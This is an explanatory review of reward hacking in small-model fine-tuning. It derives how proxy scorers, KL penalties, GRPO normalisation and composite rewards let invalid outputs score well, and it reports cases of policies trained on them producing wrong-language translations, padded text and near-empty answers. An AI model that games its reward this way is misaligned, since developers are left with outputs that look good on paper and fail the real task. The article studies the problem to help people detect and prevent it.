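# Reward hacking in small-model fine-tuning: invalid outputs that score well on a proxy and fail held-out evaluation

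## How a small model is trained against a reward, and what counts as an invalid output

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system trained to maximise a score raises it by exploiting errors in the scoring, while the quality that the developers wanted stalls or falls. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a clear case in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. They fine-tuned translation models to maximise the score of a quality-estimation model, a neural network that grades a translation without a reference translation to compare it with. For one Chinese sentence to be translated into English, this network gave a correct English version 2.84 and a German version 4.58. Late in training, translations into the wrong language multiplied while the average score kept rising.

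The policy is the model being fine-tuned, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises in place of what the developer wants. The true score is the best available measure of what the developer wants, and training never uses it. Some papers call the true score the gold reward. That name comes from an experimental design by Gao and colleagues, described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which a large "gold" model stands in for human judgement and a smaller proxy is trained on the gold model's preference labels.

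Overoptimisation is training past the point at which a rising proxy reward begins to lower the true score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model's score still improving as results on held-out evaluations or human judgements get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites a formal definition of reward hacking that requires the true score to fall. A looser definition also counts a true score that stalls. This suits small experiments better, because a stall is often all that can be detected with a noisy test set.

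### The training loop

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations of good outputs, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ so that each token $x_i$ of a demonstration becomes more probable given the instruction and the tokens before it. *OpenRLHF* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(x_i \mid \text{inst}, x_{<i})$$

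This stage uses no reward and produces the starting model for the next stage, which is a loop. The developer draws a batch of prompts, the policy samples one or more outputs for each, a scorer gives each output a number, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The loop then repeats with the changed policy. An output that the policy never samples can't receive a reward, but a rare output that scores well tends to become more common with each pass.

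The scorer may be a reward model, which is a model that has learned from human preferences or ratings to score outputs. The usual recipe shows people two outputs for the same prompt $x$ and records which they prefer. With $y_w$ for the preferred output, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the pairwise loss is

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

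The difference between two outputs' rewards is the predicted log odds that a person prefers the first, so a gap of 2 means a predicted preference of about 88%. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes. Developers therefore choose the zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sets it so that human-written reference summaries have an average reward of zero.

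A judge model is a language model that the developer prompts to grade outputs, which avoids the need to collect preference data. Wang and colleagues note that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. The developer can also combine parts such as correctness, format and length into a composite reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sums an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on a parser, the code that extracts the answer from an output so that other code can score it. A parser that looks for the final answer inside a box will miss a correct answer outside it.

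### Three ways to update the policy

Most methods aim at some version of one objective, which rewards high scores and charges for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

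The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such a penalty to limit drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for it: to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. In that paper's version, the penalty on an output is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it has become. An output that is now a hundred times as likely has a penalty of $4.6\beta$, so a flaw that raises its score by more than this still produces a net gain.

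Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises this objective in small steps. It uses each output's advantage, which is how much better the output did than expected, and clips the change in the output's probability so that no single update moves the policy far. The expectation comes from a value network, which is typically about as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it. The KL penalty is PPO's standard protection against overoptimisation, but it is not dependable. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a strong penalty blocked learning while a weak one let performance drop.

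Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value network and so saves much of the memory. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, the scorer returns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of each answer is its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

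When each answer gets one reward, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The KL term moves from the reward to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on translation, sampled 8.

He et al. did not use GRPO, but their scores illustrate what the formula does with a faulty scorer. Suppose a group contains the correct translation, scored at 2.84, the German one at 4.58, and an English one with five pieces of drinking advice added, which their network scored at 5.60. The mean is 4.34 and the standard deviation is 1.14, so the advantages are −1.32, +0.21 and +1.11. The update would make the only correct translation less probable. A gate, which is a rule that gives an invalid output zero reward whatever its other scores, would prevent this. With both faulty translations set to zero, the correct one would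 get an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each. But if every answer in a group breaks a rule, they all score zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Training on the best of $k$ samples is simpler still. The policy produces $k$ outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues used this method with $k = 8$, partly because PPO often needs a lot of memory. This selection magnifies rare faults. If 1% of samples have a fault that the scorer always ranks first, about 7.7% of the winners in groups of eight will have it. If the policy copied those winners exactly, about 47% of the next round's winners would have it. Real updates change the policy less than that, but the arithmetic fits what He and colleagues observed, since errors hardly showed in the early and middle phases and then surged.

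### Why small models get cheap rewards

Small models range from about 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. The policy of Zhang and colleagues has 124 million, and the models that Liu and colleagues trained have 8 billion. Models of this size appeal to groups with modest budgets, and human feedback is expensive. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reinforcement learning on a model of 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, and labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Liu and colleagues trained their models on five GPUs. They needed no human translations for the training itself, because a ready-made quality-estimation network supplied the main part of the reward.

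A team in that position will usually take a score that it can download, prompt or write in a few lines of code. Code has advantages besides low cost. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek-R1 has far more than 8 billion parameters, but the computation needed for retraining is a bigger burden for a small group. The makers of borrowed scorers tested them on ordinary outputs, and good agreement with people on those is weak evidence about the outputs that appear after thousands of updates against the score.

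### Invalid, wrong, padded or collapsed

An invalid output breaks a stated, checkable rule of the task. A valid output can still be wrong, as a puzzle from Zhang and colleagues shows. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and write out every step. For the target 24 and the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, the output "4+6=10, 10−2=8, 8×3=24" is correct and has a true score of 1. If the last step is "8+3=11", the output is valid because the arithmetic is right, but it misses the target and has a true score of 0.1. If the last step is "8×3=22", the arithmetic is false, so the output is invalid and has a true score of 0. Other tasks may have different rules, such as writing in the requested language, putting the answer in a required place, or adding nothing after a translation.

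The validity rate is the share of outputs that break no stated rule. It is easy to compute, but it's also easy to read too much into, since a policy's outputs can all be valid but wrong. It is most useful alongside accuracy, where it helps show whether a drop in accuracy comes from worse reasoning or from outputs that no longer do the task.

Padded or stylised outputs are longer or more polished than the task needs but break no stated rule. Reward models often favour them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the improved version was also shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Padding counts as invalid only if the developer has written a rule against it. The drinking advice became a checkable violation once He and colleagues had limited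 the ratio of a translation's length to its source's. A count of invalid outputs will therefore generally understate reward hacking, because some hacking breaks no rule.

In plain training collapse, unlike reward hacking, the policy's outputs degenerate without a rise in the proxy reward, because the optimisation itself has failed, for instance through unstable updates. Invalid outputs therefore point to a flaw in the scorer if the proxy reward is rising, and to a flaw in the training if it is flat or falling. Wang and colleagues observe that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a total breakdown of the task. The wording in papers can blur the distinction between collapse and reward hacking. For example, He and colleagues write of a "training collapse" in runs whose reward kept climbing, which should be classed as reward hacking.

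### Held-out evaluation

Held-out evaluation tests a model on prompts that training did not use, with a scorer that training did not use, or both. Many machine-learning projects hold out only the prompts, which guards against memorisation but does little to guard against a flawed reward.

| | Scorer from training | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **Training prompts** | Whether the optimiser raised the proxy reward. A rise is no evidence of quality. | Whether the proxy reward and quality have come apart on these prompts. Memorised answers can still flatter the policy. |
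| **New prompts** | Whether the gain in proxy reward carries over to fresh prompts. A hack that works on any prompt passes for success. | Whether quality improved on fresh prompts. A bad result may come from hacking or from memorisation, and the other three cells help to tell which. |

The lower left cell causes the most trouble. If a scorer overrates German sentences where the task calls for English, it will most likely overrate them on fresh prompts too, and the held-out curve will rise with the training curve. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* held out on both axes. Its evaluation prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training, and some of its judges were labellers who had produced none of the training data.

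Test problems and scorers can each differ from those used in training to varying degrees. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy on new puzzles of familiar types and on types of puzzle that were absent from training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it solved 43.5% of the puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of those of new types. A new scorer is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the reward. In one setting, He and colleagues saw a metric closely related to their reward rise slightly while a less related one dropped sharply. They suspect that the first metric, like the reward, scored outputs in the wrong language too highly.

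### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical result shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether an actual reward model satisfies them. Exact checkers, such as code that redoes the arithmetic in a puzzle, measure the true score almost without error, so a gap between the proxy score and the true score is hard to dispute. However, tasks with exact checkers tend to be narrow. Zhang and colleagues concede that results from a model this small may not carry over to larger ones.

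Translation and summarisation have no such checker, so researchers there rely on independent metrics. These metrics have errors of their own, so some human comparison is needed to catch them. Ablations, in which researchers repeat a training run with one part of the reward removed, give the best evidence about causes. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model with and without a language check, 3.96% of its translations were in the wrong language with the check and 92.43% without it. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but researchers need repeated runs to judge whether a smaller one is.

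A report of one failed training run shows that the failure can happen but gives almost no evidence of how often it does. Auditors examine the evaluation rather than the policy. They reread outputs and test the parser, the metric and the prompts, which can show that a published gain or failure came from the measurement.

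## Mathematical accounts of why invalid outputs can score well

The arithmetic of best-of-eight training, which turned a 1% fault into 7.7% and then 47% of the winners, follows from a general formula. A winner is valid only when all the samples in its group are valid. If a share $p$ of outputs is invalid at the start, invalid outputs always outscore valid ones, and the policy matches its training data exactly after each round, then the invalid share after $t$ rounds with groups of $k$ is

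$$1-(1-p)^{k^t}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 8$, the share after the first round is $1-0.99^8 \approx 0.077$. The exponent rises from 8 to 64 in the second round and 512 in the third, which brings the share to 99%.

This result depends on treating the eight samples as independent draws with the same 1% risk of being invalid on every prompt. If the policy instead produces only invalid outputs on 1% of prompts and only valid outputs on the rest, selecting among the samples can't change whether the chosen output is valid, so the invalid share stays at 1%.

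The formula also assumes that an invalid output always scores highest in its group, but the share of invalid outputs can grow even if it usually doesn't. Let $u$ be the probability that one invalid output outscores seven valid ones. While invalid outputs are rare, a group seldom contains two, so each round multiplies their share by about $8u$, and the share grows if $u$ is above 1/8. Invalid outputs could even become more common while scoring worse than valid ones on average, if enough of them score extremely high.

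If the policy moves only a tenth of the way towards the winners each round, the invalid share is 4.5% after three rounds, 22% after seven and 41% after ten. The share grows more slowly, but it still surges late, as in He and colleagues' translation runs.

### How far a learned proxy can be pushed

Most learned reward models have less extreme errors than this, and their scores track quality at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which scores stop tracking quality. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label preferences. They kept 10% of the 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

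They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and with the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

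$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their curves declined later and more gently. The best-of-$n$ curve is better supported, because Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

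Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

(One figure caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-$n$. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

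With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to data, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25, where $d = 2.5$ and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Best-of-8 has a divergence of only 1.2 nats and a gold score of 0.86. A single round of best-of-8 is far from the peak in this example, and the danger comes from training on the selected outputs and repeating the process.

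For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, which corresponds to 20 nats. If $b$ were 0.32, the peak would be at 70 nats. A 20% error in one coefficient therefore more than triples the stopping point in nats, because the ratio $a/b$ is in an exponent. A curve fitted to one proxy may thus give a poor stopping point for another.

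### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, that both are normally distributed, and that both have mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $s$, the average true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in proxy score is real, so a higher proxy score still means a better output on average. This noise doesn't explain why the true score can fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of that fall to outputs outside the range where the proxy was accurate. In their example, longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

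Many invalid outputs are extreme cases of this. A reward model trained only on comparisons between English translations has no data on German ones, so its score for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" at $n = 10$, which had a gold score of 0.48. At $n = 100$ it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it selected a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is also an imperfect judge. The experiment measures the gap between two reward models but not any gap between the gold model and people, as acknowledged in the paper.

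One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and refit the proxy. Gao and colleagues work out what their curve implies for this remedy if the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ stages, each with a fresh proxy, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. The best attainable score, found by maximising over $d$, would be $k$ times as high. Ten stages would then give ten times the gain, which is hard to believe, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

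### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They set the penalty to zero in their other runs. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from a single combination of policy and proxy sizes.

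The algebra of the penalised objective makes the finding easier to understand. Reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has an exact optimum, in which the probability of each output is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If a share $p$ of outputs is invalid at the start, and the scorer overrates each of them by $g$, the odds of an invalid output at the optimum are

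$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{g/\beta}$$

He et al.'s quality-estimation network scored a German sentence 1.74 points higher than the correct English one. If 1% of outputs had this advantage at the start, the share of invalid outputs at the optimum would be 5% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, 25% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 91% with $\beta = 0.25$. Excellent translations with the same advantage would gain just as much, because the formula depends only on the score. A stronger penalty therefore limits good translations as well as invalid outputs.

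A small KL divergence also does not guarantee that the policy is behaving well. If a policy moves all its probability to a kind of output that it originally produced 1% of the time, while keeping the relative probabilities within that kind, its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. This is less than the 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 sampling. A policy can therefore come to produce only invalid outputs at a KL divergence that sounds moderate. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while keeping KL divergence small, and they advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods.

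### How many comparisons the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. They didn't find a tidy law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $q$ of all responses suits any given prompt. The proxy is trained on $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

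$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Two limits produce this bound. First, if a policy's outputs are initially independent of reward, moving it $K$ nats from its starting point can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2qM$ suit the prompt. Even a policy that always produced the best of these would gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2qM)}$, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a proxy and a set of comparisons that reach the bound up to a constant factor, including when the labels are noisy.

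The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data justifies only 2.3 more nats. With $q = 0.01$, the ceiling on the gain is $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000 comparisons and $4.5\sigma$ for a million. A small team that can't afford more labels gives up less potential gain than it might expect, but it also needs to stop optimizing earlier.

The experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the best gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too small a difference to separate the two, and it fit slightly better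 when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the two larger proxies. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, whereas the invalid outputs in this field arise during policy training.

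In this theory, any response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward equal to the overall average. Optimizing a proxy beyond its data is then wasteful but harmless, because the policy only moves among average responses. But an invalid output can be much worse than average, as a translation in the wrong language is, so the real loss from unfamiliar outputs can be far greater than the theory allows.

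### How GRPO cancels a small format weight

Composite rewards can go wrong even when every part is accurate. Let an answer earn 1 for being correct and $w$ for being well formed, and suppose that in a group of eight answers none is correct and three are well formed. The rewards are three $w$'s and five zeros, with mean $3w/8$ and standard deviation $w\sqrt{15}/8$. GRPO gives each well-formed answer the advantage

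$$A = \frac{w - 3w/8}{w\sqrt{15}/8} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 1.29$$

and each malformed one −0.77. The weight has cancelled. A developer who sets $w = 0.01$ so that format will hardly matter gets the same update from this group as one who sets $w = 1$. In general, if $m$ of $G$ answers earn the only reward on offer, each gets $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$, so a single well-formed answer among eight gets 2.65. Some code divides by the sample standard deviation, which changes 1.29 to 1.21 but cancels the weight just the same.

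The weight stops cancelling once the group contains a correct answer. If one of the three well-formed answers is also correct, the other two each get an advantage of −0.18 with $w = 0.1$, so training discourages them, but +0.71 with $w = 1$, so training reinforces them. How often the weight cancels therefore depends on how hard the prompts are. When the policy is right 20% of the time, 17% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. When it is right 5% of the time, 66% contain none, so much of what the policy learns on hard prompts will be about format.

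Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the size of the resulting update. When $m$ of $G$ answers earn a reward of 1 and the others nothing, GRPO pushes the policy from the average unrewarded answer towards the average rewarded one, with strength

$$\frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}$$

Suppose a group of eight answers has none correct, but three are well-formed and each earns a small format reward $w$. The standard deviation of the rewards is about $0.48w$, close to the maximum of $0.5w$. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so $w$ cancels, and the group has as strong an effect as one with three correct answers. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, leaves out the division. The advantage of a well-formed answer is then $5w/8$, so a small weight has a small effect, as the developer intended.

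Learned and averaged scores have a related problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation can inflate a meaningless difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a learned reward model supplied the score, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies language models that recommend items, analyzes a reward averaged over 40 people's choices. If only one list in a group contains an item that anybody named, that list gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged under this reward, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained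 normally, and the paper treats the inflation as a worst case.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each part of the reward separately, because summing the parts first can give different results the same score. With equal weights, for example, a correct but malformed answer and a well-formed but wrong one both get 1. Separate normalisation distinguishes more of these combinations, but it doesn't help the group in which no answer is correct. The correctness part is constant there and contributes zero, while the format part still gives each well-formed answer 1.29. A weight on either part would change that part's contribution only if the developer applied it after normalisation.

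### When an auxiliary reward takes over

These sums describe one update. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, ask where many updates lead when a policy earns a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. Their model has a single prompt and three kinds of answer:

- A null answer earns neither reward.
- An auxiliary-seeking answer always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$.
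- A primary-seeking answer earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns only the primary reward, with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a policy that tries to be correct nearly always succeeds. The primary-seeking answer is correct 91% of the time and earns the auxiliary reward 10% of the time, so its total reward averages 1.01. The auxiliary-seeking answer is correct only 10% of the time but always earns the auxiliary reward, so its total averages 1.10. In general, when the two rewards are weighted equally, the auxiliary-seeking answer scores higher on average by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ is exactly 1.

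Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then ends up producing only the auxiliary-seeking answer, whichever answer was most likely at the start. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is earned. If the developer cares only about correctness, the outcome is reward hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the developer values correctness at $v_P$ and the auxiliary property at a smaller $v_A$, it is reward hacking when $\rho\,v_P > v_A$. GRPO converges on this answer because the auxiliary reward is easier to get. Dividing by the standard deviation is not the cause, since the proof also holds for Dr. GRPO, which omits that division.

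The division matters when the developer tries to prevent the takeover by reducing the auxiliary weight. Li and colleagues computed how large the auxiliary weight can be, relative to the primary one, before the auxiliary-seeking answer wins. The figures below are for $\eta = 0$, where no answer can earn both rewards.

| Success rate $\rho$ of the primary-seeking answer | Largest safe weight ratio without the division | GRPO, policy starts 85% primary-seeking | GRPO, policy starts 60% auxiliary-seeking |
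|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO tolerates larger weights than the plain method on easy prompts but smaller weights on hard ones, where the zero means the auxiliary-seeking answer won at every ratio down to 0.001. Groups with no correct answer are so common on hard prompts that the cancellation of the weight determines the result. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for most of them may not be safe for all.

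Much of this holds only in the stylised model. The proof assumes binary rewards, an auxiliary-seeking answer that always earns the auxiliary reward, and updates that exactly equal their average, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. The thresholds in the table were computed numerically for groups of eight, without a proof. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite training. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the takeover took about 10,000 updates from one starting point, and with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$ it took a million from another. A run of a few hundred updates could therefore end before any harm is visible.

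Real runs collapsed much faster than those figures suggest. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for 500 steps. With a reward for correctness alone, it solved 48.1% of held-out problems in at least one of four attempts. When they added an equal reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens, it solved 13.8%, about the same as before training, and its answers averaged nine tokens. A deliberately faulty reward for negative numbers lowered the figure to 2.6%, with 99.9% of answers negative. Cutting that reward's weight to a tenth of the total only delayed the collapse, although the same weight was safe for a 4-billion-parameter model. In the brevity runs, a KL penalty with weight 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and one with weight 1 prevented most of the learning.

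A nine-token guess is usually wrong rather than invalid under the definitions used here, since it can obey every stated rule. The same mechanism produces invalid outputs when the easy part of the reward does not depend on whether the output follows the rule. For example, a fluency score cannot enforce a rule about which language to use if it rates German and English sentences equally highly.

### Sums and gates

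When a reward is a sum, a high score on one part can offset a failure on another. Suppose the reward is a quality score plus a bonus $w$ for validity. An invalid output still beats a valid one whenever its quality score is higher by more than $w$. In He and colleagues' example, the German sentence outscored the correct translation by 1.74 points, and the translation with added drinking advice outscored it by 2.76. A bonus of 2 would therefore put the correct translation ahead of the German sentence but not ahead of the one with drinking advice. To guarantee that valid outputs always win, the developer needs a bonus larger than any lead the scorer can produce, and nobody knows how large that lead can be for a neural network.

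A gate prevents a high quality score from making up for a broken rule. If quality scores can be negative, giving invalid outputs zero would rank them above poor but valid ones, so invalid outputs must get a value at or below the lowest valid score. In the selection example at the start of this section, an invalid output would win under a gate only if all eight samples were invalid. This practically never happens when 1% of outputs are invalid, but it happens in 43% of groups when 90% are. When all eight samples are invalid, the developer should discard the prompt instead of training on the winner.

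Li and colleagues place the condition on correctness instead of validity. With $c$ for correctness, $f$ for the auxiliary reward and a positive constant $\lambda$, their reward is

$$r = c\,\frac{1+\lambda f}{1+\lambda}$$

The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, $1/(1+\lambda)$ for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that also earns the auxiliary reward. In the three-answer model, the primary-seeking answer wins for every positive $\lambda$ and every starting point, provided $\rho > 0$. In the brevity experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this reward rule kept the solve rate at 45.3% and made answers a third shorter than training on correctness alone did.

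The rule requires choosing which reward comes first. Li and colleagues train the policy briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves it least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards outputs it almost never produced before. In every setting, correctness moved the two Qwen models least, and the auxiliary rewards moved them between 2.8 and 23 times as far. But they acknowledge that a reward that moves the policy little is not necessarily a good one.

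The next table compares the rules on one group of eight answers. One is correct and well formed, one is correct but malformed, two are well formed but wrong, and four are wrong and malformed. The table gives each answer's GRPO advantage under each rule, assuming the parser can read the malformed correct answer.

| Answer | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=0.1$ | Gate on format | Li and colleagues' rule, $\lambda=1$ |
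|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formed | +1.98 | +1.83 | +2.65 | +2.33 |
| Correct, malformed | +0.54 | +1.61 | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, well formed | +0.54 | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, malformed | −0.90 | −0.65 | −0.38 | −0.54 |

With equal weights, the sum reinforces the wrong answers because they are correctly formatted. If the format weight is small, the sum strongly reinforces the malformed correct answer, which is an invalid output. Only the gate on format discourages every invalid output, but it penalizes a correct answer with a formatting slip as much as nonsense.

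The main cost of a gate appears when almost every sample fails. If a share $p$ of answers passes, then all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

when passing earns a single fixed reward. Such a group has no advantages, and only a KL term, if there is one, still affects the policy. With groups of eight and 5% passing, 66% of groups give no signal, and with 1% passing, 92% do. Combining conditions makes this worse. If 5% of answers are correct, 37.5% are well formed and the two are independent, only 1.9% pass both tests and 86% of groups are silent. Under a sum, only about 2% of the same groups would be, because nearly every group has some well-formed answers and some malformed ones. The sum thus goes on teaching format at a stage when the gate teaches almost nothing, and for a policy that can't yet produce a readable answer this may be the more useful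 lesson.

Larger groups help but require generating more answers per prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that for a prompt with a 5% pass rate, a group of eight gives on average 54% of the update that a very large group would give, and that reaching 95% takes a group of 69. DAPO instead discards groups that give no update and samples more prompts. At a 1% pass rate, it must generate about 13 groups, or 104 answers, for each group it can use. Supervised fine-tuning on well-formed examples before applying the gate is likely to take less compute, since raising the pass rate from 1% to 20% cuts the share of groups that give no update from 92% to 17%.

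## Experiments where an exact checker gives the true score

Gao and colleagues' curves compare one neural network's scores with another's, so some of the gap they show could come from errors in the gold model. Tasks simple enough for a program to judge every output correctly avoid this problem. These checks take almost no compute, so researchers can score thousands of outputs at every stage of training and measure the gap between proxy reward and true score directly. Sampling error remains, but with 1,000 test outputs, the standard error of a percentage is at most 1.6 points.

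### A learned reward model on number puzzles

The (N,K)-Puzzle (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example with a very small policy. Each puzzle required combining N numbers to reach a target K, where N was 3 or 4 and K was 13, 18, 24, 27 or 34. Puzzles with three numbers and target 18, or four numbers and target 27, appeared only in testing.

The policy was a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained it from scratch in two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The first round used 200,000 examples to teach the layout and the arithmetic, after which 99% of outputs had both right. The second used 300,000 examples to teach the policy to hit the target, after which it did so for 43.5% of puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning therefore began with a policy that rarely broke a rule but often missed the target.

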